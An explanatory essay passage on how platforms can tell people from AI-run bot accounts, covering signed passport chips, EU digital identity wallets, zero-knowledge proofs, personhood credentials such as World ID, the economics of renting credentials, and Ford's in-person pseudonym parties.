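Kevin Gosschalk thinks platforms should stop trying to work out who is human and concentrate on preventing bad behaviour. He founded Arkose Labs, which sells verification systems, and he argues that a machine can learn to do anything a person can do online.

On this view, the platform would rightly remove the spammer and leave the ticket buyer and the train bots alone, whoever owned the accounts. Most honest people also wouldn't have to prove anything. Reddit already works largely this way, since it removes spam first and asks for a fingerprint only when an account's behaviour looks odd.

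But a platform can judge conduct only after the account has done something, and Digg's moderators couldn't keep up even after tens of thousands of bans. Users can help less if they can't see an account's history. In January 2025 Reddit moderators complained that bot farms were using a new privacy setting to hide their posting histories. The setting hid posts from other users but not from Reddit's own software.

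Whether a comment breaks the rules also depends on facts about its author. A moving comment from someone who says they survived abuse breaks no rule if they did, but the text alone doesn't show whether they did.

Voting is the hardest case because one person can control a thousand accounts that each cast one sensible vote a day, and no single account does anything wrong. The platform can look for accounts that vote together, but friends and fans of the same football club also vote together. To know whether a thousand votes came from a thousand people, the platform needs some evidence about the people behind the accounts.

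## Passport chips and digital wallets: documents that carry a signature

The man who opened dozens of accounts at ABN AMRO needed only pictures of passports. Most passports issued today contain a chip with data that the state has digitally signed, and European governments are starting to put similar signed data on phones.

### Why AI can't generate a signature

An image generator can make a convincing passport page because the page only has to look like other passport pages, but a digital signature has to satisfy an equation that depends on the exact data it covers and on a key that only the issuer has.

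To sign data, the issuer runs it through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short number, and then uses its secret key on that number. We can reuse the small numbers from the example of Apple's tokens, with a secret power of 7, a public power of 3 and remainders after dividing by 33. If a state signs the birth year 2009 and uses the remainder as the hash, the hash is 29. The state raises 29 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 17, as the signature. A website cubes 17 to get 4,913 and divides by 33, which leaves 29. This matches the hash of 2009, so the signature fits the year.

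A teenager changes the year to 2005. The new hash is 25, but the cube of 17 still leaves 29, so the website rejects him. He needs the signature 31, which he could find here by trying every number up to 32. With real keys, which are hundreds of digits long, that search is hopeless. He could also claim to have been born in 1976, because that year has the same hash as 2009. Designers of real hash functions make sure that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash.

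Training an AI model on millions of genuine signatures wouldn't help it produce a new one. An attacker has to break the cryptography, steal the state's key, or get the state to sign something false, which is by far the easiest of the three.

### Reading a passport chip

A phone can read a passport chip in a few seconds. The app first scans the printed page for the passport number, birth date and expiry date, which it uses to unlock the chip. Then the customer holds the passport against the phone.

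The chip stores its data in separate groups, including one that repeats the printed details and another that holds the photo. When the country made the passport, it hashed each group and signed a list of the hashes. The app hashes the groups again and compares the results with the list, so it can detect even a single altered letter or pixel. It then checks the signature on the list with the public key of the office that made the passport. A certificate signed by the country confirms that the key belongs to that office. The app needs the country's own certificate from a reliable source, or a forger could sign false data and supply a fake certificate.

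These steps show that nobody has changed the data, but a criminal could copy the data and its signature onto a blank chip. Many passports therefore hold a secret key that never leaves the chip, and the matching public key is part of the signed data. The app tests the chip with a random number, much as Reddit tests a passkey, and a copied chip fails because it lacks the secret key. The international standard makes this test optional, so some passports don't support it.

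Some banks and government apps already read chips this way. Reading the chip would have stopped the Amsterdam fraud as the man ran it, because he had only copies of passports, with no chips to scan. The customers of OnlyFake, the site that sold pictures of documents, had no chips either. A thief with a real stolen passport could still alter his selfie to resemble the signed photo, so the bank still needs a liveness check. It also needs a list of lost passports, because the signature stays valid after the owner reports the theft.

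### Licences and wallets on a phone

A mobile driving licence is signed licence data stored on a phone. More than a dozen US states, including California and New York, offered one by 2025. When a driver sets it up, the phone creates a secret key and the licensing office includes the matching public key in the data it signs. As with a passport chip, the phone has to answer a random challenge each time, so copying the licence to another phone doesn't work.

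A mobile licence can also show less than a passport chip, which gives the reader all the printed details at once. The licensing office hashes each fact separately, including the fact that the holder is over 21. In a bar, the phone sends that one fact with the signed list of hashes, and the bar's reader checks that the fact's hash is on the list. The office adds a random number to each fact before hashing it. Otherwise, the bar could work out the customer's birth date by hashing every date in the past century, about 36,500 of them, and looking for a match on the list.

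The European Union's digital identity wallet is an app that does the same for identity cards, licences, diplomas and other documents. Each member state provides its own. The German government's *Frequently asked questions* describe how its app, d-you, will work. The user types the six-digit PIN of their identity card and holds the card against the phone so the app can read the chip. The user then gets a separate six-digit PIN for the digital ID, and needs both the phone and this PIN every time they use it. The wallet provider keeps the secret key in secure hardware that the provider can't read.

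When a website asks for data, the app checks that the site is on an official register and shows the user who is asking and for what. If the user agrees, the app sends a signed answer tied to that website, moment and request, so the site can't present it elsewhere as a new answer.

The German government doesn't plan to let users give standing consent. An AI agent opening a bank account for its owner would therefore have to wait for the owner to approve, though it could still run the account afterwards.

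### A deadline most states will miss

Every EU member state is supposed to offer a wallet by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in September that three of the 27 had done so. On 2 December a Latvian official said that practically no country would meet the deadline, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026).

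The two statements probably differ over what counts as a wallet. *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a tracker run by a company in the wallet business, marks the Danish and Italian apps as "Live / Pending" and notes that the Danish one can check age and identity but doesn't have the full set of functions. The law requires a certified wallet, and the European Commission is still working on the certification rules. According to Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets*, the EU's cybersecurity agency wrote that nobody had deployed or certified a wallet by early 2026.

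Germany plans to launch its digital identity wallet on 2 January 2027, nine days late, with about 40 partners, according to BMDS's *d-you* (2026). The first version will hold the digital ID and documents such as driving licences, but it won't support pseudonyms, payments or legally binding signatures, according to a government reply to members of parliament, Bundesregierung's *Umsetzungsstand, Projektsteuerung und technische Ausgestaltung der deutschen EU Digital Identity Wallet* (2026). The wallet will start under national law and be certified once it has all the functions that EU law requires.

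Other countries are further behind. Estonia, which has long had digital identity cards, only invited bids for a digital wallet in May 2026 and thought it might take a year to sign a contract, according to RIA's *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*. France's app has more than 3.2 million digital IDs, but Biometric Update's *France's national digital ID scaling up after graduating from pilot* reports that only about 525,000 users, one in six, had confirmed their identity in person at a town hall.

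Public agencies have to accept wallets from the end of 2026. Some private companies have to accept them from the end of 2027, including banks and mobile operators, which must identify their customers by law. If operators used the wallet for every new SIM card, phone numbers would become better evidence too.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature is only as reliable as the check the office made before signing. Walsroder Zeitung's *Wie Kriminelle mit echten Pässen unter falschem Namen reisen* describes criminals who travel under false names on passports issued by Germany. The chip and photo are genuine, so even special airport equipment finds nothing wrong. In September 2026 Germany's interior ministry promised to deal with a case of large-scale deception in naturalisations (*Innenministerium zieht Konsequenzen nach Passbetrug durch Chinesen* (2026)). Anyone who becomes a citizen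 by deception can apply for a passport that passes every chip test.

Germany also issues a chip card to citizens of other European countries for identifying themselves online. They apply at a local citizens' office with a foreign passport or identity card and proof of address, and can then use the card to open a bank account, according to Willkommenszentrum Berlin's *Unionsbürgerkarte (EU citizen card)*. The clerk may have to check identity cards from more than two dozen countries. If the clerk accepts a forged one, the applicant gets a card whose chip carries a genuine German signature, and the bank never sees the forgery. The bank can't compare faces either, because the card has no photo (Stadt Rosenheim's *eID card*).

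The government says past fraud with this card came from problems at the offices that issue it, and it has left the card out of the wallet's first phase. This seems wise, although a Spaniard in Berlin will have to wait for Spain's wallet before she can identify herself with a wallet.

Fraudsters can also trick the rightful owner. WebID, a German company that checks identities by video call, studied more than 2,100 cases from late May to November 2026 in which people had been talked into opening accounts for money launderers (*Falscher Job, echtes Konto*). *Bankbetrug durch falsche Jobangebote* (Hesse, 2026) reports that fake job offers were a common method and that the victims used their own genuine identity cards. The figures come from one company and don't show how often this happens overall. A chip or a wallet would have accepted all of these people because they had the right card and would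 have typed the right PIN, whereas an employee on a video call can at least ask why they want the account.

Phone theft is easier to guard against than renting. If the wallet allows three guesses at a six-digit PIN, a thief has three chances in a million, and the owner can permanently lock the wallet remotely. But the government admits that people who deliberately share their device can "only be legally pursued, but not technically prevented". Someone who rents out their identity may not even have to hand over the phone if they approve requests themselves.

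Many honest people won't be able to use the wallet. The German app needs Android 13 or iOS 18 and a security module in the phone. The German government expects it to work on more than 80% of mobile devices, which could leave out nearly one in five. Users must also know the PIN of their identity card. Heeger and Steiner warn in *Das Soll-alles-können-Projekt* (2026) that the PIN requirement and the cut-down first version could make the launch a flop. Legal guardians can't yet use the app on someone else's behalf.

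Companies therefore have to offer another way to prove identity, and a fraudster will choose the weakest one. If a bank accepts either a chip or two photos, for example, someone with a forged photo can avoid the chip check. In 2022 a researcher from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, fooled several video identification services, and health insurers had to stop using video identification.

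A chip route can still help the bank catch that person. In the earlier example of 100,000 applicants, the detector caught 90 frauds but also flagged 999 honest people. Suppose 60% of the honest applicants switch to the chip. The detector still catches 90 frauds but flags only about 400 honest people. Almost one flag in five is right, up from one in twelve, and there are fewer than half as many cases to check. The bank's staff could use the time saved to examine the remaining photo applications more closely, or see those applicants in person.

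### Easy proof and the demand for it

A website that asks for a passport photo today loses customers who find it too much trouble, and has to protect the copies it keeps. A wallet removes most of that burden, so sites that never needed to know their users' age or name may start to ask. Biometric Update's *Ireland on track for EUDIW deadline with launch of digital wallet* reports that social media platforms could be using Ireland's wallet for age checks by the end of 2027.

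Digital rights groups fear the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). A German civil liberties group titled its November post on the wallet *EUDI löchrig wie ein Käse* (2026), meaning "EUDI full of holes like a cheese".

The wallet's defenders reply that it reveals less than a photo of a passport. A user can prove they are over 18 without giving a name or birth date. Using the wallet is voluntary, and a website can't refuse pseudonyms unless the law requires it to identify people. Each website must also register in advance what data it wants, and the app blocks any request for more.

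The register offers only limited protection against unnecessary data requests. The German government says that the country's registrar will check who a company is and whether its entry is complete, but not whether it needs the data. It argues that EU law doesn't require this check and that nobody could carry it out. A shoe shop could therefore register a request for birth dates, and the app would ask users to approve it. Anyone can look up the entry and complain, and a data protection authority can ask for the registration to be withdrawn. These measures may work against large companies that journalists watch, but probably less well against thousands of small ones.

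The German wallet won't include a photo at first, but the government expects EU rules to make one mandatory. A signed photo would help a bank or notary check that the right person is on a video call. But any website that persuaded someone to share it would also get a high-quality picture of their face.

### Whether the designs prevent tracking

Proving only one fact doesn't by itself make a person anonymous. The signature that comes with the fact is a long number that no other document shares. If a woman shows the same signed "over 18" to a wine shop and a dating site, the two companies can compare signatures and see that they have the same customer.

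Germany's answer is to issue documents in batches and use each one once, so that the wine shop and the dating site see different signatures. But the issuer made all of those signatures, so if it kept a record and the dating site handed over its data, the two could work out who she was.

In another design, the issuer would confirm each request live over a secure connection. Websites would receive no signature, so they couldn't later prove to a buyer that leaked data was genuine. The German government rejected this design because the issuer would learn who used their ID and when. The table compares the designs for someone who shows only that they are over 18.

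| Design | Can two websites link her visits? | Can the issuer and a website identify her together? | Does the issuer learn of each use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signed document, used repeatedly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Single-use signed documents (Germany) | No | Yes, if the issuer kept records | No |
| Live confirmation by the issuer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | No | No |

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a small example, a phone has a secret number, 7. Everyone knows that 2 raised to the secret number leaves 13 when divided by 23, and the phone has to show that it knows the secret. It picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴, which is 16. The website replies with a random challenge, 3. The phone multiplies the challenge by its secret, adds its random number to get 25, and sends the remainder after dividing by 11,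 which is 3. (Dividing by 11 is safe because 2¹¹ leaves 1 when divided by 23.)

The website calculates 2³, which is 8, and 16 × 13³, which is 35,152 and also leaves 8 when divided by 23. The results match, so the phone passes. The exchange reveals nothing about the 7, because the website could have made it up by choosing the challenge and the answer first and working backwards to the 16. Someone who doesn't know the 7 can't cheat this way, because they have to send the 16 before they see the challenge.

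The proofs proposed for wallets apply the same idea to a longer statement, that the user has a valid state signature on data that includes "over 18". The signature stays hidden, so there is nothing to compare. But the German wallet won't include these proofs at launch, and the government can't say when it will, because European experts are still discussing them. Until then, protection against the issuer depends on what records the issuer keeps as well as on mathematics.

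Privacy also depends on the wallet provider. Because the provider's hardware holds the keys, the phone has to contact it each time someone uses the digital ID. The government says that the provider knows users only by a pseudonym and that the central systems collect no data about use. These rules are sensible, but users can't check from their phones that the provider follows them. Websites can also recognise a returning visitor by cookies or an IP address, and no kind of signature prevents that.

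Perfect privacy would also make renting easier. If nobody can link two proofs of age, one adult could approve proofs for a thousand teenagers, and each website would receive one valid proof from an unknown adult. If the signatures can be traced, an investigator could notice that the proofs all came from the same wallet. A design that hides the user completely therefore needs another way to limit how often one person can use it.

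## World ID and personhood credentials: one credential per person

Personhood credentials are meant to limit how often each person can use a service while keeping users completely anonymous. An issuer gives each person only one credential. The holder can use it to show a website that they are a real person the site hasn't already counted, without revealing anything else.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case for the idea. Its 32 authors, who include DiResta, come from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and non-profit groups. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company behind World ID, the largest system of this kind. The paper discloses this connection and says it endorses no particular system.

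### Five kinds of check and their faults

Adler and colleagues expect AI to make online deception worse in two ways, because AI-run accounts are becoming both harder to tell from people and cheaper to run. They sort existing defences into five classes and find a fault in each:

| Existing check | Examples | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural filters | CAPTCHAs, browser tests | Capable AI can pass them |
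| Economic barriers | Paid subscriptions, credit card checks | They shut out people with little money |
| Detection of AI content | Watermarks, detection software | Capable AI can get around it |
| Documents and appearance | Selfies with an ID, video calls | AI can fake them, and they reveal too much about honest users |
| Digital and hardware identifiers | Phone numbers, email addresses, security keys | One person can get many of them |

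On the last row, Adler and colleagues conclude that none of these identifiers is scarce enough to show that two users are different people. The SIM farm in Latvia is an extreme example.

Detecting AI content would also miss an AI system running a thousand accounts that only repost what real people wrote, because those accounts contain no AI-written text.

These faults don't make the checks useless, and Adler and colleagues want to add personhood credentials to them rather than replace them all.

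### What AI can't do

The case for personhood credentials rests on two things that Adler and colleagues think AI can't do:

1. AI systems can't pass as people offline.
2. AI systems can't break sound cryptography.
3. So if an issuer checks people offline and protects the credentials with cryptography, AI systems can neither get a credential nor forge one.

Step 1 is true in that a program can't walk into an office, but the proposal doesn't require a visit. An issuer could accept a passport online, because its owner once had to go through an offline process to get it. The issuer then has to check that the applicant owns the passport, and an altered selfie like those in the Amsterdam bank fraud could fool that check even if the issuer reads the passport's chip. So Step 1 is a much better argument for credentials that people collect in person than for ones they apply for at home. An attacker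 can still pay people to collect credentials in person.

Step 2 depends on mathematical problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that nobody knows how to solve quickly, though nobody has proved that a quick method doesn't exist. Online banking and passports depend on similar mathematics, so a quick method would do far more harm there than by allowing fake forum accounts. A dishonest issuer is a more realistic danger, because it could create credentials for people who don't exist. Websites couldn't detect them, since the design hides who holds each credential.

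Even if both premises hold and an AI system can't get a credential by itself, someone who has one can let an AI system use it. Adler and colleagues welcome this when a person openly vouches for their own AI agent, because a website can suspend the person if the agent misbehaves. They also warn of "authentication farms", where people secretly lend their credentials to bots. As with a passkey, the website can't tell whether a person or a bot is operating the account, so the credential helps against bots mainly by limiting how many accounts each person can open.

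### Counting someone without knowing who they are

Adler and colleagues set two requirements for personhood credentials. First, an issuer may give each person at most one credential, which must expire or periodically require its holder to prove that they are still the person who enrolled. Second, the holder must have a different pseudonym on each website, and nobody should be able to link the pseudonyms, even if the websites and the issuer pool their records.

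A small example shows how both are possible. When a woman enrols, her phone picks a secret number and calculates a public number from it, say 7 and 13, as in the earlier zero-knowledge proof. The issuer checks that she hasn't enrolled before and adds the public number to a list, but never sees the secret.

The woman then joins a forum. Her phone turns the forum's name into a number, say 3, raises it to the power of her secret, 7, and takes the remainder after dividing by 23. Since 3⁷ is 2,187, the remainder is 2, which becomes her pseudonym on the forum. Her phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the secret behind this pseudonym matches one of the public numbers on the issuer's list. The forum learns that she is on the list, but not which entry is hers.

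A week later she tries to open a second account under another name. Her phone does the same calculation and gets 2 again. The forum already has a user with that pseudonym, so it refuses. If she sends a different number, the proof fails. If she picks a new secret, the matching public number isn't on the list. To add it she would have to enrol again, and the issuer should recognise her.

On a dating site whose name gives the number 12, her pseudonym is 16, because 12⁷ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 23. With numbers this small, the two sites could find her secret by trying all eleven possibilities. They can't tell that her two pseudonyms belong to the same person when the numbers are of realistic size. The issuer can't help them, because it knows only the 13.

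A website can also allow several accounts per person. For three accounts, the phone could add a 1, 2 or 3 to the site's name before the calculation, which gives three pseudonyms that nobody can connect. The phone could also add the date, so that the pseudonyms change over time. Porcelli proposes a system based on the EU's digital wallet that uses a number unique to each credential and time period. If a website's pseudonyms changed every month, it would be harder to build a long record of anyone, but a person banned in May could return in June without being recognised.

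Lost phones cause a similar problem. Someone who loses her phone needs a new credential, but a new secret gives her new pseudonyms and a clean record everywhere. To cancel the old credential, the issuer has to know which one was hers, which means keeping more information about her. Adler and colleagues suggest credentials could expire quickly instead, so she only has to wait a short time for the next one. But if each renewal comes with a new secret, banned users can get back in too.

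### World ID

World ID, which started as Worldcoin, is the main test of the idea so far. Citation Needed's *Worldcoin* describes how a new user downloads an app and finds an Orb, a metal sphere that scans their irises. The system compares the scan with earlier users' scans and issues a World ID if none match.

Comparing each newcomer with everyone else requires extreme accuracy. If 18 million people had enrolled, even a program that mistook two strangers for the same person once in a million comparisons would wrongly match each newcomer with about 18 of them, so almost nobody could join. To turn away just one honest newcomer in a thousand, the program could make no more than one mistake in 18 billion comparisons. Irises are better suited to this than faces because they differ much more from person to person.

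By April 2026, 18 million people had scanned their irises, according to an executive quoted in Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise scale authentication*. Worldcoin has grown quickly since it announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, but by April 2026 people had used their credentials only 150 million times, an average of about eight times each. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that World's proof that someone is human still requires a visit to an Orb. World also offers a passport-based credential that doesn't require one, according to Biometric Update's *World ID keeps growing with passport credential option*.

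Zoom is World's newest large partner. Torpey (2026) explains in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that employers have been able to use World ID since October to show that people on video calls aren't deepfakes. The system compares the face photo from the Orb, a live selfie and frames from the call. If all three match, everyone on the call sees a "Human" badge. The badge stays on that Zoom account for 24 hours, or up to 30 days if the employer prefers, though a month-old check is weak evidence of who is on camera now.

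The first partners for the Zoom product include Bain Capital, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds. Pantera and Bain's cryptocurrency arm have a financial interest in World's success because they have bought its token, WLD. Singal (2026) reports in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* that World has also launched tools for banks, including a way to verify AI agents. According to Torpey, World hadn't named a bank as a customer.

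### Paying people to enrol

World attracted many of its users by giving them tokens, which in Kenya were worth about 7,000 shillings, or roughly $50. *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, says more than 350,000 Kenyans registered within a week of the launch.

In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered the Worldcoin companies to delete the biometric data they had collected in Kenya, because they had used tokens to induce people to consent (*Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others*, 2025). The Katiba Institute, which brought the case, says the court also banned further collection.

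The Philippine privacy commission objected to the payments too. An official said people got between 2,000 pesos (about $36) and $100 in tokens for their scans, according to Ronda's *NPC halts TFH biometrics collection* (2025). The commission ordered Tools for Humanity, which developed World ID, to stop processing personal data there. It also cited a lack of transparency and excessive collection of biometric data, according to BusinessWorld's *Tools for Humanity asked to stop operations*. The company planned to ask the commission to reconsider. Its local operator said "We don't store, sell, or purchase biometric data", according to Daily Tribune's *Tech firm to appeal NPC privacy order* (2025).

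Hong Kong's privacy commissioner had already told the project in May 2024 to stop scanning, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". That objection would apply even if the project paid nobody. To recognise people who try to enrol twice, an issuer has to keep something it can compare with the next scan, even if it deletes the original images and encrypts what remains.

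The payments also weaken the system's security, because someone who enrols for $50 and has no other use for the credential loses little by selling it.

### People who sold their World IDs

This had already happened by May 2023, before World's full launch. Worldcoin said it had found people who were given incentives to sign up for a World ID that then went to someone else's app, according to Cryptonewz (2023). ForkLog's *Worldcoin to bolster security to tackle the biometric black market* reports that buyers in China, where the app wasn't available, used these registrations to collect sign-up bonuses. It quotes a tweet that put the price at "$30 or cheaper" and the bonus at $20. Anyone who paid $30 presumably expected the tokens to rise in value.

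The Orb worked as intended in these cases, since each registration came from a real person with their own irises. The sales happened afterwards, or the buyer arranged them in advance. TechRadar's *Like selling your virtual soul* describes iProov research on people in Latin America and Eastern Europe who similarly sold their identity documents and pictures of their faces.

One defence is to check the owner's face again. World's Face Auth compares a selfie with the photo from the Orb, which the user keeps on their phone. This makes an outright sale much less useful, because the buyer has a different face. *BioBind* (2026) describes a draft design that would instead compare the faces in a sealed-off part of a cloud server, then link the result to the user's credential and the website's particular request. Users would find this harder to tamper with than a check on their own phone, but they would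 have to trust a server that sees their faces.

Neither check stops the owner from renting out the credential and looking into the camera whenever the renter asks.

### What a rented person costs

When an attacker rents a credential, c in the cost model is the price that a person charges to lend it. Suppose, as before, that an account earns $3 and costs $0.10 to run with an AI system. If every sign-up works, the attack is profitable only when the credential costs less than $2.90 per account. At the 2023 price of $30, an attacker who wanted a single account would lose $27.10.

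But an attacker can use one credential, like one SIM card, to open accounts on many websites. The table divides the credential's price by the number of websites where the attacker uses it, and includes a hypothetical price of $300 for comparison.

| Websites where the attacker uses the credential | Cost per account at $30 | Cost per account at $300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30.00 | $300.00 |
| 11 | $2.73 | $27.27 |
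| 160 | $0.19 | $1.88 |

At $30 per credential, the attack becomes profitable with 11 websites. With 160 websites, about as many as the Latvian SIM farm served, an account costs less than one opened with an American text-message code. A credential would have to cost more than $464 to make the attack unprofitable at that scale. Unlinkable pseudonyms help the attacker because the websites can't tell that they share a customer.

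Adler and colleagues reply that a limit of one credential per person should raise the price, because there are fewer to buy and an owner who sells her only credential can no longer use it. That is convincing for outright sales, but an owner can also rent out her pseudonyms on websites she never visits and keep using her credential elsewhere. If she has no interest in online dating, she loses little by letting someone else use her pseudonym on a dating site, unless the website or the issuer can punish her for it.

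The price also depends on who will sell for the least. If a website accepts a global credential that doesn't reveal its holder's country, an attacker can recruit wherever people most need the money, much as buyers of phone codes choose the cheapest country. EPIC's *Paying for Iris Scans* quotes a worker who said "The money will help me" about one Orb booth.

The limit is more effective when an attacker needs many accounts on the same website. A thousand votes on one forum would require credentials from a thousand people, which would cost $30,000 at $30 each, while a thousand American text-message codes would cost about $260. After a ban, an attacker who rents credentials also has to find another person, while one with a SIM farm can plug in another card.

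Finding people is harder than buying SIM cards, but possible. If each person could have only one account per website, the Latvian farm would have needed about 306,000 people to create its 49 million accounts. World enrolled more people than that in a week in Kenya, though it could advertise openly, while a criminal would have to keep that many people quiet.

Repeated face checks raise the price further. A ten-second check every day adds up to about an hour a year. If the owner charges $15 an hour, an account that earns $3 a year is no longer worth renting, even if the credential is free. At $1 an hour, it could still be worth renting. Honest users would also spend about an hour a year on each website that demanded its own daily checks.

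### Ford's in-person gatherings

Bryan Ford, a computer scientist at EPFL in Switzerland, proposes the pseudonym party, which uses neither scanners nor documents. It relies on the fact that a person can't be in two places at once. Ford first proposed the idea with Jacob Strauss in 2008 and develops it in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (Ford, 2020).

People gather in a closed-off area, and the organisers shut the entrances at a set time. As people leave one at a time, an organiser scans one code from each. Nobody gives a name, and people can wear masks. Each person gets a digital token that works until the next gathering, perhaps three months later. Everyone can watch the scanning and check that the published list has no more tokens than there were people. World ID lacks this defence against dishonest issuers because an outsider can't watch every Orb and count the people it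 scans.

Gatherings in different towns have to close their doors at the same moment, or someone could attend two. Noon in one country is the middle of the night in another, so Ford suggests varying the time or dividing the world into three regions, though some people near the regions' borders could then collect two tokens. Organisers could also invent a gathering and use deepfake videos as evidence, so Ford would choose people by secret lottery to travel to other towns and check.

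He also proposes a defense against people who buy tokens or force others to hand them over. Each person goes into a private booth, where a machine prints one real token and several fake ones. Only that person knows which is real, and they can't prove it to anyone. Someone who is paid or threatened can hand over a fake and keep the real one.

This could work well for a vote, because the system can accept fake votes and quietly leave them out of the count. It is less useful for opening an account. If the website refuses the fake token, the buyer knows at once that it is fake, and if the website lets the account post normally, the fake token works as well as a real one. A platform could instead let everyone post but count only the likes from real tokens.

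A gathering also takes time. If it lasts two hours and people want $15 an hour to attend for someone else, a token costs at least $30, and the buyer has to pay again after it expires. Honest people have to spend the same two hours, and those who are in prison, ill or at work may not be able to come. Ford suggests that people at work could agree to location tracking during the gathering to prove they weren't at another one, but this would give up some of the privacy the system is meant to protect.

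### Choosing an issuer

Every way of issuing credentials leaves someone out. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document, so a credential based on government ID would exclude them. Nearly everyone has irises or fingerprints, but some people live far from a scanner and others refuse to use one. Adler and colleagues therefore favour having several issuers, so that people who distrust one can use another.

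Adding issuers also lets attackers get more accounts. If a forum accepts credentials from three issuers and can't tell when the same person has used all three, an attacker needs only 334 people for a thousand votes. A website could reduce duplicates by accepting issuers that serve different groups, such as residents of two different states. Issuers that rely on the same identity card could also check privately whether someone has already used that card with another issuer. Neither method would catch a person who gets one credential with a passport and another with an iris scan.

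A single issuer would avoid this problem but have a lot of power. A hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. A private issuer could put profits first, particularly if it also promotes a cryptocurrency. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* notes that Tools for Humanity was the only distributor of Orbs, although it eventually wanted others to issue World IDs too. Adler and colleagues suggest that governments and other organisations could run an issuer together, with ICANN as a possible model.

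Websites would also gain power. Today, someone whom a platform bans by mistake can usually open another account with a new email address or phone number. With one credential per person, honest users could no longer do this, and neither could spammers. A platform that adopts these credentials therefore needs an appeals process with staff who can correct mistaken bans.
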